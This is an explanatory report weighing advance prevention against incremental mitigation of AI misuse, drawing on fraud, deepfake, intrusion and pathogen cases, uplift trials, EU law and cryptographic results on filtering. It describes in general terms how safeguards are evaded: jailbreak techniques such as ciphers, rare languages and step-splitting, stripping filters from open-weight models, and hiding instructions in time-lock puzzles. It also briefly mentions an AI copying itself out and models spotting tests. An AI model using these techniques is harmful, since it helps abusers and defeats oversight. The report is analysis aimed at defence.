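# Preventing AI misuse in advance versus reducing harm step by step

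## What misuse is and the two ways of dealing with it

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and image generators. Companies train these models on huge collections of text and pictures, and anyone with access can use them to write, draw, program and answer scientific questions. This range of abilities attracts swindlers, spies and abusers as well as paying customers.

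Developers and governments can respond to misuse in two broad ways. Prevention in advance means identifying harmful uses and blocking them before a model is released or before it answers a request. Incremental mitigation means releasing the model with partial safeguards, watching how people use it, and reducing harms as they appear. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse.

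### What counts as misuse

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. For example, a poisoner who asks a chatbot for a lethal dose is misusing it, but a doctor who unknowingly follows its wrong dosage advice is not.

Harm can also come from the AI system itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes involve no ill intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Structural risks arise among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. These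 distinctions are useful because a hostile user and a hostile AI system call for different defences, but the categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company.

Shah and colleagues also require that the harm go against the developer's wishes. That seems too narrow, because some developers want the harm. The application DeepNude, for example, was built to remove the clothes from women in photographs. Anderljung and Hazell rightly count such cases as misuse. They also concede that "harmful" is a political word, and they keep to cases that most of society would condemn.

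The first of four such cases that will recur in this report is fraud. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with Claude-written personas while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Messages counted against a quota, and the apps sold refills.

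The second is the sexual deepfake, a fake image or video that puts a real person in a sexual scene. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the platform X over its chatbot Grok, after reports of about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, thousands of which appeared to show minors (cited in Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026).

Anthropic describes extortionists, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, who used Claude to break into company networks. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

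The last is help with a pathogen. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service reached Claude through American servers and exchanged thousands of messages with it about a plan to give a bird flu virus mutations associated with spread among mammals. Anthropic judged the *uplift* (how much more the researcher could do with the system than without it) to be small and mainly clerical. Nobody was hurt, but the worry is that the same plan could cause harm with better help.

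### From the training data to the injured person

Suppose a man wants a nude picture of a colleague and has her photograph from the company website. Several people could stop him, or limit the damage, at different points.

Developers can act earliest when they choose the *training data*. A model trained without nude images is bad at making them, which is why OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the data for its DALL-E 2 image generator. Filtering is laborious and imperfect. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, explains that the datasets are enormous, filters make errors, and whether an item is harmful often depends on context (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

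*Trained refusals* come next. After the main training, the developer trains the model further, typically on human ratings of its answers, until it declines requests like this man's. The model usually keeps the ability to help, and a *jailbreak* is a way of getting it to do so. Users have written forbidden requests in cipher, translated them into languages rare in the training data, or split them into steps that each look harmless.

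The developer must then make a *release decision* about whether to offer the model at all, to whom, and in what form. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can continue to supervise its use and can withdraw it. If it releases an *open-weight* model, anyone may download the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and no one can recall those copies. The man can run one at home and alter it, without the checks the company runs on its own servers. Users of early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, an update on technical safeguards, found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Filtered training data holds up better here than the other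 safeguards, since the man would have to teach the model what was left out of its training.

If the model stays on the company's servers, his request goes through *classifiers*, separate programs that label a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden. One can block his prompt and another can block the finished picture. Classifiers also produce *false positives*, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or flags. For example, DALL-E 2 once rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

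*Account checks and monitoring* look at the user rather than a single request. The company can ask for identification, look for patterns across many conversations, and close accounts. This layer mattered most for the dating apps, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product and no single exchange showed the deception or the money. But users can evade these checks by rotating their access through resellers, as the studio did.

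If the man gets his picture, how much it hurts her depends on *defences outside AI*. A social media platform can match the file against fingerprints of known images and take it down. For other crimes, the equivalent is a patched server, a spam filter, or a chemical supplier that screens its orders. Such preparation is part of what policy writers call societal resilience.

The remaining measures are *remedies*: prosecution, compensation and changed rules. Some of them also encourage prevention earlier in the chain. American law limits how much a cardholder can lose to credit card fraud, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* similarly proposes making AI developers legally liable when their models cause harm. For the colleague in this story, a remedy comes late, because punishing the man won't make other people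 forget the picture.

Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the Misuse Chain. They conclude that later interventions can be more precise than earlier ones, because someone acting later knows more, such as what the user made and where he sent it. Every layer of protection misses some misuse, so developers use several so that one may catch what another misses, a practice known as *defence in depth*.

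### The case for each strategy

The case for preventing misuse in advance is strongest when even one occurrence would be unacceptable. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to harms of this kind, those severe enough to significantly harm humanity. A developer cannot wait for the first case and learn from it, so it works out beforehand which abilities would make the harm possible, tests each new model for them, and has safeguards ready for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Supporters of this approach accept that the developer will have little evidence at that stage.

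Anderljung and Hazell say that preventing misuse in advance is worth the downsides when late interventions are weak, the harm is large, and there is a way to block it that mostly spares legitimate users. One of their examples is a drug-discovery program. In 2021 two researchers reversed its scoring so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within a few hours, on a 2015 laptop, it generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a predicted lethality above that of known chemical weapons. Nobody synthesised them, and Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on chemical synthesis probably matter more than any restriction on the software. But late interventions are weak in this case, because little can be done to reduce the harm once someone has released a nerve agent in a crowd.

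The argument for incremental mitigation is that developers can only guess how people will misuse a system before release, but can learn from logs, complaints and actual harm afterwards. A thief and a network's own security staff may ask the same question about how best to break into that network, so the wording alone may not reveal the intent. Most societies deal with deliberate harm incrementally too, with police mainly finding and punishing crimes rather than trying to preempt them all. Early blocking also restricts everyone, including academics who would otherwise study the model and find its faults. Developers who release successive systems and use each to make the next one safer call this practice iterative deployment.

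The information argument is strongest where knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a program that designed new ones. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. Anthropic's biological classifier did not intervene in most of this work because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. The company concluded from such cases that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical fields, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. This is a restriction in advance, but Anthropic arrived at it by observing how people used Claude.

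The obvious drawback of incremental mitigation is that somebody gets hurt first. At least 25,000 people had already chatted with the false personas in the two weeks that Anthropic examined. X did not restrict Grok's image tool to paying subscribers until after an outcry. It then announced measures against editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

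Few organisations follow only one strategy. Anthropic, for example, blocks high-risk pathogen work in advance but looks for fraud rings after the misuse has happened. Shah and colleagues insist on acting early, but they also assume that AI abilities will grow without sudden jumps, so developers can test and correct their safeguards along the way.

### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about misuse tend to shift between three claims: that safeguards can prevent all misuse, that they can prevent the worst misuse, and that the benefits of prevention outweigh its downsides.

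Hardly anyone claims that prevention can stop all misuse. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 review, expect safeguards to fail to stop some incidents, and Shah and colleagues aim to reduce risk to "adequate levels" rather than to zero. So a new jailbreak does not refute their position, even when the person who publishes it announces that prevention has failed.

The evidence is mixed on whether safeguards can prevent the worst misuse. The bird flu researcher did all the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that subject. This did not end the project, but by Anthropic's own estimate it reduced the help available. Another user, working through a reseller, used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because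 the application aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Company classifiers also offer no protection when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

The claim about cost is separate again. One can believe that safeguards would stop the worst misuse and still find them too expensive. One can also doubt that they would stop a determined state laboratory and want them anyway, because it is better if fewer people are able to commit a massacre. Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for weighing a particular safeguard. In simplified form it is

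(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ benefit per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly blocked)

where a result above 1 means that the safeguard prevents more harm than it destroys benefit. The full version has one more factor, for safeguards that only hinder what they flag. A filter that blocks outright can do without it.

Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them misuse, and a filter catches 90% of the misuses while wrongly blocking 1% of everything else. If one misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as one ordinary use does good, the filter prevents about nine times as much harm as the good it blocks, so it is worth having. If one misuse does only ten times as much harm, the same filter blocks about eleven times as much good as the harm it prevents. The break-even point is near 111. In practice, nobody knows the harm figure for a pathogen to within a factor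 of a thousand, so people who agree on everything else can disagree about whether it is above or below the break-even point.

People disagree about which harms to block in advance and how much residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, to accept for the sake of the benefits. Prevention is easiest to justify for pathogens. Fraud is mostly left to incremental mitigation, since a swindler's message looks like anyone else's and a bank can often return the money. A rule based on scale fits sexual deepfakes poorly. Each one injures a single person, but the injury can't be undone, and few honest users need to undress a photograph of a real person. X announced its restriction within weeks of the outcry, so it seems it could have had one at launch. People disagree most about network intrusion, because thieves and owners who want to patch their systems use the same skill to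 find vulnerabilities, and the damage can range from a stolen customer list to an attack on critical infrastructure.

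## Can harmful uses be predicted before release?

A developer that wants to block harmful uses in advance has to know what to block. It may fail to foresee a *capability*, so that the model can do something nobody at the company expected. It may know the capability but fail to foresee a *use*. Anthropic knew that Claude could hold a charming conversation, but the dating-app studio's use of that ability was hard to foresee. Or it may foresee the use but misjudge the *scale*. By January 2026 it was well known that people use image generators to undress women, but not how many such pictures Grok would produce. Better tests can reveal a missed capability, but X could not have learned from any test of the model how many people would want such pictures once the tool was part of a social network.

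It is also much easier to predict a kind of misuse than a specific instance of it. A bank can be sure that scammers will clone voices to impersonate its customers, even if it doesn't know which customers or when. Developers need to predict only the kind of misuse to build a filter for it. OpenAI has conceded that it cannot predict every way people will abuse its technology, which is certainly true of instances but less obviously true of kinds.

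### How developers try to predict misuse

Most attempts to predict harmful uses begin with *threat modelling*. Analysts work out who might attack, what they want, how much skill, money and time they have, and what steps they would need to take to cause harm. Then they ask which of those steps a model could make easier. A state laboratory full of virologists needs different help from a lone graduate who has never grown a cell, so a model that is useless to one can be dangerous when used by the other. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of testing models before release, observe that developers increasingly ask what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do.

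A threat model can only cover the threats its makers think of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist for developers who want to argue that an AI model is too weak to help hackers. It covers insiders and poorly funded attackers, uses outside the intended purpose, and interactions with other technologies. One item is to include at least one threat that is missing from the literature. This is sensible advice, but developers who follow it still can't tell whether their list of threats is complete.

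*Dangerous-capability tests* measure whether a model can perform the steps that the analysts worried about. Evaluators give it exam questions or practical tasks and compare its score with that of human experts. When models did worse than experts, developers could argue that the models would add little to what an attacker could already do. Developers can mostly no longer make that argument. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and models now beat experts on most of the biology tests in use. A high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because doing well on a test doesn't show that the model could help someone succeed in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies nevertheless added safeguards to new models in 2025, because testing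 could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking a biological weapon.

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities does not guarantee that a model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind such tests. One is that a model gains a dangerous ability only after simpler ones that evaluators can watch for. If a model can gain the dangerous ability without the simpler ones, evaluators get no warning. Evaluators must also assume that they have thought of every ability an attacker might discover and use. *Declare and Justify* says they might eventually be able to defend this assumption for misuse, but that threat modelling was not mature enough in 2024.

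*Uplift trials* test people instead of models. Researchers give some participants an AI system and the rest only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. The comparison group usually has internet access because the trials are meant to measure what AI adds to existing tools (the marginal risk). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids calling these studies "uplift" because the word doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured, or whether AI helped or hindered. This caution is justified because results vary widely with the task.

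### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked without guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease.

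Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and almost every intermediate step was reached by more of its members. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The trial is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74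 to 2.62. AI therefore probably provides a modest benefit and is unlikely to provide a huge one.

The effect looks much bigger in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who answered biology questions or did programming tasks. AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The comparison also includes a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant effect.

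One explanation for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. Hong and colleagues' first analysis seemed to support this, because 56 participants with AI had requested the right DNA but only 12 assembled it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chats and notebooks. They found that only 29 participants had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, and that the models had frequently given wrong advice. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the hands-on work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

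Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Novices will have no more manual skill next year, but a reassuring result that depends on a model's errors may not hold for the next model.

Trials are also too slow to run before each release. METR, one of whose researchers helped run this one, estimates that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. A model might then be on the market for months before anyone learns that its safeguards are too weak. METR would accept this only if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which rules out open-weight models.

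### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have erred in both directions. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's outcome before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with a median of 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

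Forecasts in another survey were wrong in the opposite direction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that o3 already matched such a team, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Specialists underestimated what models could answer but overestimated what novices could do with the answers.

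Predictions about misuse in general can be tested over a longer period, using a report from February 2018. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described 19 kinds of attack using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They warned that these were neither definitive forecasts nor a complete list, so it would be unfair to score them simply as right or wrong. A fairer test is whether a developer who prepared for them would have prepared for the right things.

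Harmful uses of AI for fraud and hacking have been largely predictable. Brundage and colleagues expected chatbots to win people's trust through long conversations, which is how the dating apps made their money. They saw that AI would ease the tradeoff swindlers had always faced between writing to many victims and writing convincingly to each. They also expected AI to automate much of the work of hacking, although they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used it. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI-assisted scams and blackmail as well documented and cited growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. Some of the predictions took more than five years to come true. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the autumn of 2025.

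The political predictions have a more mixed record. Brundage and colleagues predicted realistic videos of leaders saying things they never said, and in March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and few people seem to have believed it. They also predicted mass persuasion tailored to each voter. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which AI-generated content was as persuasive as content written by people, but these experiments do not show that such content has changed the result of an election.

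The physical attacks that Brundage and colleagues described have mostly not appeared. In one scenario, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins a ministry's own robots, recognises the finance minister and explodes beside her. No assassination of that kind is publicly known, nor is any terrorist attack by a swarm of autonomous drones. Brundage and colleagues had noted that much of robotics was advancing more slowly than other AI research.

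Brundage and colleagues missed two of the misuses that now worry people most. None of their 19 scenarios involves a biological weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had stopped several foreign scientists from using its models for work that could have led to one (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic Just Revealed That It's Stopped Foreign Agents From Using Claude*). The scenarios also leave out sexual deepfakes, although people were already sharing face-swapped pornography on Reddit while Brundage and colleagues were writing. The researchers mention it as an early sign that viewers will stop trusting video, so they thought of the harm to public debate before the harm to the women in the pictures.

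The omission of biology is easier to understand. In early 2018, most AI programs did a single task, such as recognising faces or imitating voices, and OpenAI had not yet published its first GPT model. Analysts thinking about face recognition would foresee its use by assassins, but they were unlikely to foresee a single program that could discuss virology and many other subjects with anyone who asked.

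### What users add after release

Even a perfect test of a finished model would not show everything people could do with it, because some improvements come from outside the model. Goemans and colleagues call these *non-model gains*. For example, a developer might release a model after finding that it can't discover unknown flaws in software, but non-model gains could still let people use it to find them.

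After a model is released, a user may give it more computing power per problem so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement *inference gain*. One such technique allowed Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A criminal may therefore not need to jailbreak a company's model if a free one can match it with more computing power.

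Another user may build a better system around the model, with tools, detailed instructions and several copies that divide the work (*systems gain*). Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. These additions cost little compared with training a model, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

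Finally, someone may have something the developer's testers lack, such as classified data, unpublished information about a pathogen or a government's list of secret software flaws (*asset gain*). Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training compute would have. But they admit that people outside the institutions holding such assets cannot easily estimate the effect.

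Testers try to anticipate harmful uses by giving a model tools and time before release. But a few testers with a deadline will try fewer things than all the people who later use the model. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in a test.

Critics reply that the model still limits what a system can do. They note that the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and conclude that the model remains the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model matters, but answer that more people can reach a dangerous level as cheap systems improve, even if the best systems don't. How much this matters depends on the harm. A larger number of capable criminals is most of the problem with fraud, but one capable group is enough to cause a pandemic, so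 the limit set by the best available model matters more there. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if responsibility moved from model makers to the firms and cloud providers downstream, though the paper's examples hold up regardless.

Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing models after release, as users discover new techniques, and to forecast how much those techniques will improve performance. They think forecasting is most promising for inference gain, where performance rises fairly regularly with computing power, and least promising for asset gain.

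In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build, because some abilities emerge only after release. This would avoid having to recall a dangerous model. But it would make prediction harder, since regulators would have to judge a system's risks from a plan, and evaluators already struggle to judge them from the finished model.

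### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 borrows an idea from product safety to define how much foresight it requires of companies. EU machinery rules already required manufacturers to consider predictable ways people might ignore the instructions, such as a worker reaching into a running machine to clear a jam.

The AI Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition covers more than deliberate harm, and includes a well-meaning manager who relies on a scheduling tool to decide whom to dismiss.

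The duty applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A provider must estimate the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, test the system, and warn customers about the risks in the instructions. It must repeat this process throughout the system's life, using what it learns from monitoring after sale. General-purpose models come under separate rules. Makers of the most powerful ones must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which the Act also defines partly by what is reasonably foreseeable.

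The word "reasonably" limits the duty to misuse that a competent provider should have expected, given how people behave and what was known at the time. A duty to foresee every misuse would put all providers of flexible tools in breach from the first day, however careful they were, so it would give them no reason to take more care. The Act also limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and it accepts that some risk will remain.

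By this standard, whichever law applies, it would be hard to call the use of Grok to digitally undress women unforeseeable, because people had been making sexual deepfakes for eight years. The dating apps are a less clear case, though a provider could at least have expected romance fraud. Companies can also be expected to foresee more as others publish what they find. Now that Anthropic has described the studio's methods, its competitors can hardly claim not to know about them.

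One weakness of the standard is that it depends on expert opinion, and experts can all be wrong at once. If most of them expect an ability to arrive after 2030 and it arrives in 2025, a company that shared their view has a decent excuse, but that doesn't help the victims.

### When the broad kind is enough

Supporters of prevention can accept nearly all of this and still argue that they don't need to foresee much. A classifier that blocks work on making a virus more contagious will block it for a terrorist, a student or a state laboratory, so developers don't have to predict who will ask. The broad categories of misuse also change slowly. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 list of malicious uses covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, much of which Brundage and colleagues had anticipated in 2018.

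This reply is less convincing because some predicted kinds of misuse are too general to guide safeguards. One of the 2018 scenarios was that AI would give unskilled people abilities that used to take skill. That describes the present fear about pathogens, but Brundage and colleagues illustrated it with self-aiming rifles, and no engineer could have derived a biological classifier from it. A developer can test for and block a more specific kind of misuse, such as help with making a virus more contagious.

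Knowing what kind of misuse to expect also doesn't tell developers when it will become possible. METR advises building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because a good classifier probably takes a team of engineers months to develop, and using it early gives them time to reduce false positives. This means that models will refuse some biologists' requests before anyone has demonstrated the danger. For pathogens, slowing some research seems better than acting too late and risking a great many deaths. Fraud has been an obvious kind of misuse for years, and the difficulty is recognising it.

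## Can a harmful request be told from a harmless one?

Fraud is hard to recognise because a request for help with it can be worded exactly like an honest request. A marketing agency and a scammer may both ask a chatbot for a friendly email that reminds an employee of a deadline and asks her to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the chatbot never receives. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use this kind of phishing to argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

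### The argument from context

Their example is part of a broader argument that developers cannot block all misuse, even misuse that everyone expects. Its premise is that the harm in a request depends on who is asking, why, and what happens next. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask the same question about keeping cells alive. An accurate summary of a news story can do damage if someone presents it misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy, so a model that never wrote a false sentence would still be useful to a propagandist.

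The argument also assumes that requests often don't state their purpose. Honest users rarely say why they are asking, and a stated purpose may be a lie. Finally, it assumes that a filter relies almost entirely on the text of the conversation.

If harmful and harmless requests can have the same wording, a filter that has only the text must treat them alike. Suppose one in a thousand people who send a given text is a criminal. The filter must either help the criminal or turn away the other 999 people too. A better filter would have the same problem, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the senders apart.

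This means a developer can't block all misuse and still serve everyone else. It could block all misuse by switching the model off, but that turns away every honest user too. The practical question is how many honest users it has to turn away, which depends on how often the premises hold for a given kind of request.

The argument that harm depends on context doesn't hold for some material. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user wants them for, and Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to train models to refuse them. They originally put non-consensual sexual images of adults in the same group, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture has consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike a refusal to write emails. So the context argument is correct for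 the man with his colleague's photograph, but it hardly matters because few honest users need such a picture.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety is mostly not a property of the model alone, and that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that training models to refuse can slow down casual offenders.

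Their case is weakest for pathogens. They argue that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a developer who wanted to be sure of not helping would have to block all bioengineering. But a developer can do a lot of good without being sure. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for a detailed plan to make a virus spread more easily between humans, and the possible harm is enormous. A developer can refuse that request from strangers and still answer general bioengineering questions, such as those about yeast.

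Developers could also give a filter more context. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge intent better. They oppose giving it that access because doing so breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and because thieves could steal the data.

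People can remain unsure even when they have far more information than a filter does. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity for its September 2026 report on biological misuse, it found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts. It could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm or were doing legitimate science (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, CNN). A harmful project can also be divided into parts that each look innocent (*Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Tom's Guide).

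### What cryptographers have proved

The context argument is about missing information. In July 2025, Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters can also fail when the harmful instruction is in the text, because finding it takes too much computing.

They rely on an idea from cryptography called *computational indistinguishability*. Two collections of texts are computationally indistinguishable if no program with a limited running time can tell which collection a text came from noticeably better than by guessing. The collections may still be different. For example, someone with the key can read a well-encrypted letter, but nobody else can tell it from a string of random characters in a reasonable time.

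Ball and colleagues also assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long, predictable amount of computing to solve. In the standard version, from 1996, the maker multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get a number n, and picks a random number r. Solving the puzzle means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, squaring that, and so on, t times over. The solution is

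r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The maker knows the two primes and can use them to shrink the exponent, which gives the answer almost at once. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do all t squarings in order. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The main theorem is about filters that check prompts, which companies usually make much smaller and faster than the model because a filter of the same size would add greatly to the cost and delay. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. Each harmful prompt hides an instruction inside a time-lock puzzle that looks like ordinary text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction,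 but the filter doesn't have enough time even to detect the puzzle.

Another theorem covers filters that check answers. Such a filter receives both the prompt and the answer, and may even run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is another, about equally fast, whose answers look the same to any efficient filter but are harmful by some measure. ("Efficient" roughly means that the running time doesn't grow too quickly as the problem gets larger.) The harm emerges only when someone spends more computing on the answer than the filter can, or when the answer takes effect in the world. Their everyday example of an answer that is hard to judge is a complex cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends dropping certain kinds of client.

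Both theorems prove that bad cases exist, not that they are common. The model in the prompt theorem has a special routine for extracting and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". The proofs do not show that an ordinary filter will miss an ordinary request for a nerve agent, or how often it will miss a disguised one. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is a fair summary of the worst case, but only tests against real attackers can establish whether the holes are large or whether criminals can find them.

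Ball and colleagues respond to the charge that their model is artificial by pointing out that cryptographers have often dismissed a weakness as contrived before somebody exploited it. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly artificial flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network to take more than $60 million. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the version of their paper that appeared at a 2026 conference, also argues that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This argument is a good one when the outside body is a regulator, because a dishonest company could build such a model on purpose. It is much weaker for a company filtering a model that it trained itself.

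In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that a model that can produce any text has a perfect filter only if the policy is *decidable*. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever do something harmful when run is not, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Under an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

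People may almost never ask for those texts, however. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate, but they have no general method for building it. Ball and colleagues add that even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. Amer and colleagues sensibly conclude that a rule should specify how many errors it tolerates, under what use and against what attacker, instead of ordering a system never to output something harmful.

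They also prove that controlling what a program does can be easier than judging its text beforehand. A monitor that can observe and stop every action can perfectly enforce a definite list of forbidden actions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences close to the harm, though a fraudulent email contains no action for a monitor to stop.

### Whether judgment must lie inside the model

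Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly from their theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They mean that a company can't make a powerful model it doesn't trust safe by putting filters around it, because the model itself has to be able to recognise harm. In the 2026 version, they add that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own.

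The theorems support the negative half of this claim, that an external filter that uses little compute cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. But it doesn't follow that the model's own judgment would succeed, and Ball and colleagues themselves cite work in which commercial models' safety training also failed.

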